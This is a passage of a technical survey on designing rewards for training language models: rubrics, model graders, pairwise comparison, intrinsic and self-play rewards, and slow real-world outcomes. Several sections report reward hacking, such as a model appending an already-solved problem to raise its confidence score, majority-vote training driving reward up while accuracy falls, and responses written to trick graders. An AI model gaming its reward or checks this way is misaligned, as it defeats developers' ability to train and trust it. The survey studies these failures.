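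*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, addresses padding by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so extra detail counts only once the essentials are in place. Under this rule the padded medical answer would score zero, but so would the short one, because the rubric lists the formula as essential. The model learns nothing from a group in which every reward is zero. The rule therefore depends on the rubric's author choosing the essentials well. If the author had labelled the formula as merely important, the short answer would score 0.52 and the padded one would still score zero.

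The main idea is to decide separately for each criterion whether a program can check it. The models in this work answer questions about images. For a criterion such as "gives the time on the clock as 10:15", a language model copies the time out of the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never receives the correct time, so it can't copy that by mistake. For criteria that need an understanding of language, a model grader judges the response. The grader doesn't receive the image, since it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response for something the response never stated.

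Yu and colleagues compared this mixed method with ordinary RLVR on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using three open training sets. The original model averaged 73.5 per cent over 15 benchmarks. RLVR raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4 per cent, and the mixed method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The further gain is a modest 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers picked the best checkpoint of each run by its results on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods.

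They also tested the grader itself by writing 1,000 deliberately bad responses and counting how often it gave unearned credit. It did so on 11.5 per cent of criteria for responses that discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, and on 18.0 per cent for responses written to trick it. Without the program's checks, the figures rose to 15.1 and 21.2 per cent. On ordinary responses, the grader was right about 95 per cent of the time with or without the program, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have seen no reason to keep the program. These errors matter in training because a model that finds a way to get unearned credit can use it repeatedly.

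### Comparing answers in pairs

It is usually easier to say which of two stories is better than whether one deserves a 7 or an 8, and pairwise grading takes advantage of this. Group-relative scoring needs only the differences between rollouts, so the grader can compare them with one another. If a story beats five of the seven others in its group, its reward is 5/7.

Comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each rollout with a single one from the same group, which takes 7 or 15. For each pair, its model grader lists how the two answers differ, turns those differences into new criteria, and rates each criterion from −2 to +2. Code combines the ratings, and programs check hard requirements such as word limits. Jia and colleagues argue that fixed rubrics with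 weighted sums need scores that mean the same thing across prompts, which a model grader can't reliably give.

Pairwise grading does not remove a grader's biases. A grader that prefers long answers will still prefer the longer of two. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting and annotators' habits among what reward models tend to learn instead of quality. The language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose technical report describes a pairwise grader, was therefore trained with a length penalty to stop its responses from growing.

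Motwani and colleagues combined pairwise grading with a changing rubric. In their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half of the total weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each earlier one has a weight of 0.125. The model therefore has to work on a new criterion before it has had time to exploit the previous one, and it can't abandon what it learned earlier. The grader is a frozen copy of the model from before training, but the method differs from intrinsic rewards because people wrote the criteria.

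The trained model was Qwen3-4B, and the main baseline applied a complete, fixed rubric from the start. On FictionBench, a set of story prompts for which GPT-5.2 judges the responses, the baseline levelled off within a few hundred steps, while Rubric Curriculum RL was still improving after 1,000.

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
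| Criteria added in stages, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% |
| Criteria added in stages, pairwise comparison | 73.9% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from pairwise comparison. Adding criteria in stages raised the win rate less but kept the model's writing more varied. Models trained on the fixed rubric with absolute scores repeated themselves more and sometimes inserted stray words from other languages.

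Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new model's to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, since the annotators had no part in the training. But they compared the new model only with the original, so the claim that it beats other training methods still depends on model judges. Those judges also gave somewhat inconsistent results. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the new model's stories in 59.2 per cent of pairs, but its average rubric score for them was slightly lower than for the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

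On HealthBench the method improved the original model's score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the fixed rubric. Most of the gain came from the stages, and absolute scores were almost as good as pairwise ones, with an improvement of 13.4 per cent. Motwani and colleagues point out that health criteria are easier to check. Whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is close to a question of fact, and deciding it takes less judgement than deciding whether a story has a clear plot.

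### Training the grader

All these designs can use either an ordinary language model as the grader or one trained to grade. The trained grader writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and training rewards verdicts that match known labels.

Yu and colleagues trained a grader on about 18,000 graded examples, using the combined verdicts of several frontier models as labels. Training raised the share of criteria it judged correctly from 71.7 to 95.0 per cent, where "correct" means only that it agreed with the frontier models. Simple imitation of those models' outputs had already reached 94.3 per cent, so reinforcement learning added little. Even the best version made at least one mistake on about one response in eight.

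A grader trained this way also learns through RLVR, because a program can check whether its verdict matches the label. The program doesn't check the grader's reasoning, so the grader can be rewarded for reaching the right verdict for bad reasons. For example, it might prefer the better of two essays because that essay has more headings. The *Step 3.5 Flash* report describes a second model that looks for such cases and reduces the grader's reward when it finds them. In tests over 200 training steps, this raised results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark.

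A grader that has a reference answer may not need to reason. Su and colleagues' grader answered only yes or no and still beat the fixed rule, but they left open how much reasoning is needed to compare a response with the reference.

### When the model outgrows its grader

A fixed rubric stops being useful once the model has learned to satisfy it, because a criterion that every rollout meets provides no training signal, just like a problem that every rollout solves.

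*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. When all the current responses to a prompt earn full marks on a criterion, another model compares them for differences in quality that the rubric misses and writes a new criterion about those differences. The other criteria stay as they are. The test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on video scripts, with about 5,400 training prompts and 596 test prompts. The original model scored 63.7 out of 100, training with fixed rubrics raised this to 72.0, and replacing criteria during training raised it to 75.8. New criteria that penalised a flaw in the current scripts worked better than ones that rewarded a desirable quality.

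Revising a rubric does not always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods for revising rubrics to the same task, and both did slightly worse than a fixed rubric. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final test, which may have favoured Tian and colleagues' own method. However, people who compared scripts without knowing their source also preferred the ones from that method.

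New criteria help only if the grader can tell whether a response meets them. In many of these experiments, the grader is a stronger model than the one in training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade a 7-billion-parameter model, and Tian and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus to grade a 4-billion-parameter model. A developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a grader. Motwani and colleagues came closer to that situation, using a grader no stronger than the model at the start of training. Their method worked better on larger models, with the trained model's win rate against the original rising from 54.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 per cent at 14 billion. That is encouraging for developers, but even the largest of these models is far below the frontier.

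One way to keep a grader useful is to give it information that the model being trained doesn't have. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues let the grader consult source material that they withhold from the model during training. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a search agent research each question before it writes the grading criteria, because a model that relies on memory tends to write generic criteria about clarity and coherence. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, using criteria that GPT-5 wrote after such research. It scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, which were 3.8 and 3.2 points above the best comparable models. Some of those models had trained on 16,000 prompts or more. The comparison models also differed in other parts of their training, so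 the research step may not account for the whole difference.

Another way is to use more computing power for each verdict. In one experiment, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) runs a tournament in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the reasoning behind different answers. In another, a model looks at ten frames of a simulated robot's attempt at a task, rates its progress on a 20-point scale and repeats the rating three times. In both experiments, the model's judgement supplements a closed verifier but doesn't replace it. The tournament result has a weight of only 0.1 and is added to a reward for correct answers. The ratings of the robot's progress, by default, adjust the reward only for attempts that succeeded.

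### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

The most ambitious version is a generalist grader, one model that can judge work in almost any field. Public knowledge of OpenAI's attempt to build one comes from press reports and inference. In August 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had been developing a "universal verifier" for reinforcement learning, in which one language model consults various sources to check and grade another's answers. This combines a model grader with tools and extra computing power, much like the published methods. The report gave no measure of how well the verifier worked or how much of OpenAI's training relied on it.

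The other clue is OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That July, the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Contestants have to write proofs several pages long, and a program cannot check a proof in ordinary language by comparing it with a reference answer. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to using more computing power while answering, and said the company had not built a narrow system for the task. Some observers concluded that OpenAI must have trained the model with a grader that could judge proofs, and that the same grader could judge work in other fields.

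Neither conclusion necessarily follows. The model could have learned much of its skill from problems with checkable answers and transferred it to proofs. OpenAI also had former olympiad medallists do the final marking.

Even if a model grader did produce the result, proofs are comparatively easy to judge. Trained mathematicians usually agree on whether a step follows from the earlier ones, while expert readers of short stories agree far less. Success with proofs would show that a model can replace a program when the standard of correctness is clear and only the format is informal. That would cover a good deal of valuable work, including parts of science, engineering and law. It would be much weaker evidence that a model can judge fiction, business strategy or design, where the experiments by Motwani and colleagues suggest that a grader's absolute scores are a poor guide.

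## Can a model supply its own reward?

An intrinsic reward comes from the trained model's own outputs or confidence, with no outside check. In published experiments, such rewards have drawn out ability a model already had, sometimes almost as well as rewards based on correct answers. The gains tend to reverse when training continues on a large set of problems. Intrinsic rewards therefore seem able to supplement outside checks but not replace them.

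A model that grades its own work against a written rubric, as in Kimi K2's self-critique reward, counts as a model grader here because the criteria come from outside the model.

### Majority voting

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without an answer key. It treats the most common answer among the model's rollouts as correct. Rollouts that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

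Suppose 28 of 64 rollouts answer 12, 20 answer 15, and the other 16 give scattered answers. Rollouts that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 28/64, or 0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.50, so group-relative scoring gives +1.13 to each rollout that answered 12 and −0.88 to each of the others. An answer key would produce the same update if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct, training reinforces the error and makes the right answer less likely.

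The effect compounds. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, which depends on how strongly training penalises change. With a factor of 2, chosen here for illustration, the shares would develop as follows:

| Full updates | Answer 12 | Answer 15 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
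| 0 | 43.8% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 21.7% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 7.7% | 6.2% |

If the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share, that share approaches 100 per cent. In practice, each update moves it only part of the way. He et al. call this process sharpening, because training makes the model even more likely to give the answers it already tended to give.

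The vote can also go wrong by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from cases where the model's most common answer is itself wrong. If the starting shares in the table were the model's true probabilities, a sample of eight rollouts would contain more 15s than 12s about 27 per cent of the time. More rollouts reduce that risk but don't correct a mistake the model usually makes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex problems the majority may reflect this kind of systematic mistake.

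Voting nevertheless produced large gains. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME after training on its questions without the answers. Zuo and colleagues repeated the procedure on three other benchmarks, and the model's average over all four rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, despite a small fall on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The average for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose less, from 26.8 to 35.0 per cent. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others.

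On the AIME, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right at first, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly received zero reward. Even when most rewards are correct, though, every positive reward can go to a wrong answer. If 11 of 64 rollouts share one wrong answer and the other 53 are wrong in different ways, 83 per cent of the rewards are correct, but group-relative scoring would give each of those 11 rollouts an advantage of +2.20.

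He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent on competition problems before training, when a vote among 1,024 rollouts decided each answer. After training, its single answers averaged 68.1 per cent. If training had only taught the model to give its usual answer every time, its accuracy could not have risen above that of the original vote. He and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's real ability to solve problems.

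Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, such as the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9 per cent on the easiest problems of MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and 36.3 per cent on those of medium difficulty. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably held back by something other than mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and the score rose to 71.2 per cent. The gain was 16.8 points on the hardest problems, where knowledge matters more, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

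### Confidence as the reward

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward doesn't, so in principle it can apply to any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a method called Intuitor on a measure named self-certainty. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the measure is:

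self-certainty = −(average of ln(V × probability) over all V tokens)

The reward is the average of this value over the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0, probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 0.43, and 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 2.08. The value is the same whether or not the favoured token is right, so the method relies on models tending to be less confident about things they do not know.

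Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test coding, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
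| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% | 37.9% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better on code, which the training data did not include. It barely raised scores on MMLU-Pro.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 9.0 per cent on MATH-500 before training, because it often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Ten updates with self-certainty as the reward raised its score to 36.8 per cent. Ten updates are very unlikely to teach a model that much mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability.

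The model that scores confidence has to change along with the model being trained. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the average confidence score, but accuracy then collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this in their runs.

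### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, tested training with rewards that contain no information. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, an exam held after the Qwen model's release.

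Random rewards should cancel out, since a bad rollout is as likely to be rewarded as a good one. Researchers disagree about why models improved anyway. One explanation is that the clipping rule, which limits changes in probability, biases training towards whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen's mathematics models, this is reasoning in the style of computer code. Others calculate that this bias is too small to matter, and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

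Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that prompt wording can substantially change the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models, which also complicates comparisons.

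Memorised answers cannot explain every such effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour by itself, and some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

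A gain on an old benchmark with a Qwen mathematics model is weak evidence for any intrinsic reward, unless the researchers also tried random rewards. Zhao, Kang and colleagues did, and found that random rewards made training collapse, while rewarding self-certainty gave stable improvements, including on Llama and OLMo models. This suggests a model's confidence contains some information about the quality of its answers.

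### What happens when training continues

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a 2025 paper by Shafayat and colleagues, drew attention to reward hacking under majority voting. A later study by He and colleagues tested how general the problem is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer matched or beat rewarding the correct answer on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A model earns the maximum reward once all its rollouts agree, even if their answer is wrong.

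The same rise and fall appeared with four confidence rewards. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts, but nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

How a model fails depends on the reward formula. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which favours short responses, and the model's answers became shorter. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. Rewards for low entropy, or little uncertainty about the next token, led the model to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. The model deteriorated most slowly when the reward was based on self-certainty or majority voting.

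*No Free Lunch*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, attributes the early gains to models learning the correct output format. It attributes the later losses to training that suppresses transitional words, which support reasoning, at points where the model is uncertain what comes next. This explanation is incomplete, according to He and colleagues. In their comparisons, base models began with more uncertainty than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner, so uncertainty alone does not predict which models will benefit.

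To look at sharpening directly, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in its initial answer.

Extra computing power did not help. Majority-vote training remained stable for a full pass through the data with 8 rollouts per problem, but it collapsed within 220 updates with 16 rollouts and within 180 with 32. Qwen3-4B also collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. These results are discouraging for developers who want to scale the method up, though all the models in the study are tiny by frontier standards. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek stayed stable throughout, so a well-prepared starting model may last much longer.

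Small datasets are safer. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one test, the model's majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 problems, yet the model still improved on other competition problems. That improvement cannot have come from learning the answers it was rewarded for. As with random rewards, the training seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

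How long a model trains on majority voting before it collapses may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. As described, the test needs correct answers, because it defines collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the correct rewards, although He et al. say that it doesn't need them.

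Some researchers are trying to make the gains last. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses and uses only part of the resulting signal. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings back an outside check, using an external tool so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

### Self-play

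In self-play, a model sets its own tasks and learns by solving them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model do this with programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

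A Python interpreter checks each proposed program. The program has to run without errors, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output twice. For solving a task, the model earns a reward if Python confirms the answer. For proposing one, the reward depends on how often the model's own attempts succeed:

reward for the proposal = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

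A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to the hardest task that the model can still solve, with one success in eight, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues say that the rule favours moderate difficulty.

This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found concerning for safety.

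Absolute Zero removes the need for people to write problems, but its answers still have to pass a closed verifier. R-Zero, another self-play method from 2025, drops the verifier too. According to He and colleagues, its proposer earns the most for problems on which the solver is about 50 per cent confident, while the solver learns from majority votes. Like other voting methods, it can reward a mistake that most of the solver's answers share, because no interpreter checks them. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer and a solver built from the same model practise answering questions by searching for information. They need no human-written questions but rely on an external search environment.

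### Keeping the answer but not the verifier

VeriFree and a similar method, RLPR, also use the model's own probabilities, but they need a reference answer for every question. They therefore resemble intrinsic rewards less than they resemble the graders that Su and colleagues trained to compare answers.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFree, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning and the training software then inserts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer at that point. If the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples and the correct answer is six, the model will assign "six" a low probability and the reward will be small.

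When only one wording of the answer is correct, this reward equals the average score from an ordinary verifier. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary verifier would give it 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.8 every time, which makes the updates less noisy. The equivalence fails when an answer has several correct forms, because a model that usually writes "1.6" may assign a low probability to "8/5".

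Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a specialised model grader. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent with VeriFree and to 65.9 with the grader. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on the smaller models. VeriFree did not need a second model in memory, but the training questions all had reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. A legal opinion or a short story has too many acceptable versions for the probability of any single one to be a very useful reward.

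### Letting the model check its own work

He and colleagues expect more from rewards that depend on something outside the model, since a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model improves. They also tried an intermediate design, in which the model checks its own solutions to a number puzzle. A solution is an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic.

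Around the 200th update, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving. The score of a Qwen3-1.7B model tuned to follow instructions rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. For the version without that tuning, the method worked with only one of the two checking prompts.

At least one leading developer, DeepSeek, has used a related idea. Its mathematical proof model, DeepSeekMath-V2, learned partly from rewards based on self-verification, though He and colleagues note that its implementation differs from theirs. Success on mathematical proofs, including OpenAI's olympiad proofs, is only weak evidence about fields where experts disagree.

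## Can training use outcomes that take days or months to arrive?

Developers already train models on tasks that run for hours, as long as the tasks run on computers that can be copied and restarted. Outcomes that take days or months are much harder to use, because each one carries little information and the model can't build on it until it arrives. A few companies run automated laboratories, hoping to use experimental results as rewards. The most detailed public account, from the start-up Periodic Labs, describes a model that learns to interpret measurements the laboratory has already made.

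### How much a late result can teach

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, which is what the answer to a yes-or-no question provides when both answers are equally likely. The limit is the same for a ten-second task and a ten-month one. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in each result is:

information in bits = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

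The outcome of an attempt gives 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50 per cent, but only 0.14 bits when the rate is 2 per cent, because failure was nearly certain in advance. Sixty-four attempts at the lower rate give about 9 bits.

Group-relative scoring also provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. At a 2 per cent success rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), compared with 28 per cent for a group of 16. Success rates can fall quickly as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 82 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 20-step task in about 2 per cent of attempts. For a 40-step task, the rate falls to about 0.04 per cent, and only about one in 44 groups of 64 rollouts contains a success.

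When a success does appear, it has a large effect. A lone pass among 64 rollouts scores +7.94, while each failure scores −0.13. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes this pattern under pass-or-fail rewards, where the model usually gets no signal and then gets an outsized one.

Running more attempts in parallel helps with both problems but does not shorten the wait. Only attempts by the updated model can show the effect of the last update, so fully on-policy training has to proceed in sequence. One hundred successive updates take at least 33 days on 8-hour tasks and over eight years on 30-day tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, which would take about nine and a half years with 8-hour tasks.

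### Ord's argument and the replies

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model learns per token from text prediction and from reinforcement learning. He estimates that a model predicting text learns at most about 16 bits from each token, and probably about 3 for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or fail learns less than 0.0001 bits per token.

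Longer tasks provide less information per token. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guessed that one attempt used about a million output tokens, so the model would learn less than one bit per million tokens, roughly a millionth of what text prediction provides. He cited the writer Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

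Ord acknowledged that reasoning models had clearly improved with reinforcement learning. His best guess was that the shortage of information limits the breadth of those gains, so reinforcement learning could make a model excellent at the tasks it trains on but bring fewer unexpected improvements elsewhere. He also cautioned that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment.

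The reply *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) centres on that last point. It argues that most of what a model learns from text prediction is irrelevant to any particular task, while a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. With reinforcement learning, models can improve noticeably in as few as ten updates, which almost never happens with text prediction. The reply also compares reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which provides information at every token. If the number of bits determined how well training works, imitation should work far better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well.

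DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this reply, since it suggests that a small amount of well-targeted information can improve a model substantially. Its accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold, yet its roughly 5.3 million rollouts would have provided only about two-thirds of a megabyte in total if each had carried one full bit.

The reply helps less with slow outcomes. Even on the reply's account, reinforcement learning can make only fairly small changes to what a model already does, and the model must succeed reasonably often before training starts. Ten updates on 30-day tasks would still take 300 days. Ord's measure, bits per unit of computing power, may also miss the main constraint here. An agent might design an experiment in a few thousand tokens and then wait three weeks for the result, so the limit is the number of results rather than computing power.

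In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from using 100 times more computing power to answer questions takes about 10,000 times more computing power in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

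### Giving credit to the right step

A late reward also does not show which actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. Basic group-relative scoring does not address this problem, so when a 200-step attempt succeeds, training reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions.

One approach is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the chance of success at each point in a task. Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 30 to 60 per cent when an agent finds the cause of a bug, then falls to 10 per cent when the agent deletes the wrong file. Training can credit the first action with +0.3 and the second with −0.5, whatever happens at the end. PPO uses a critic, but *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that training one the size of a language model takes a lot of compute and is especially hard when rewards are rare. The critic then has to learn from the same few successes as the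 model.

Newer methods try to work without a separate critic. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticises group-relative scoring for judging every step against the average result from the start of the task, even though the expected result changes as the agent works. In its method, the language model reassesses the steps once the result is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty about each action to decide how far to score that action separately. This needs no extra rollouts.

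Such methods may reduce the number of attempts that training needs, but they don't make the result arrive sooner. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind as mainly redistributing a reward that comes from outside. If a critic's estimate replaces the result entirely, training doesn't have to wait, but the model then trains on a prediction.

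### Getting rewards sooner

Scoring partial progress lets a model learn from attempts that fail overall. In a small experiment on sorting words into categories, *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compared a reward for exact matches with a graded reward for closeness in meaning. Over 100,000 attempts, the exact-match reward stayed at essentially zero and gave the model nothing to learn from, while the graded reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so these figures don't show how many more answers were right.

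On long tasks, the partial score often comes from a model's judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, describes one method that scores each step for promise and progress and another that applies rubrics to software work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, suggest rubrics for the steps of a scientific experiment. But an agent can learn to look as though it is making progress when it isn't, and Pachocki has said that models still need to be taught to judge unfinished work. Lambert recalled on Interconnects that step-by-step scoring once seemed the most promising way to scale training in mathematics and code, before simpler methods prevailed.

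Developers can split a long task into parts that can each be checked reliably. They could replace a 30-day software project with thirty one-day tasks, each with its own tests, and complete 100 successive training updates in 100 days. But the tests might not reveal that a database design from the first day makes a feature on the last day impossible. Developers could also begin training near the end of the task and move the starting point back as the model improves. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies such a curriculum to language-model agents and traces the idea to robot control. This method requires restarting from a saved state, which is possible in a simulated office but not in a real business.

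Asynchronous training updates the model with whatever results are ready while slower attempts continue. According to Kourabi and Patel, replacing the model's weights during a rollout can double the number of updates in the same period. However, some of the training data becomes stale because it comes from earlier versions of the model. If a developer updates a model every day, a result that takes 30 days to arrive reflects the behaviour of a model 30 versions old.

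Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights old data by how likely the current model is to produce them compared with the model that did. Small differences multiply across the tokens of an answer. If the current model is 1 per cent more likely to write each token of a 1,000-token answer, the exact weight for the whole answer is about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate the update. Developers limit these weights or discard the worst tokens, which makes the correction less exact. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that even moderately stale data can damage language-model training, although older game-playing programs learned from old records without trouble.

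Simulation produces outcomes faster than the real world, but less accurately. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained in simulation with a reward written by a language model. Without varied physical conditions or a safety instruction, the resulting controller moved the real robot at 0.0 metres per second. A later method, DrEureka, varied conditions such as friction during training. Without its procedure for choosing sensible ranges, 15 of 16 settings produced jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

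A calculation or a prediction can replace the outcome in the same way. *Generating Stable Materials with Large Language Model Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* rewards a model for designing crystals with favourable computed energies. The trained model's crystals have higher predicted stability, but this does not show that they can be made in a furnace. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to other language models. Testing a proposal properly would require a training run, so a frozen model instead predicts the gain in a single call, based on records of real experiments. The proposing model may learn to find ideas that the predictor overrates, much as language models learned to exploit the imitation reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

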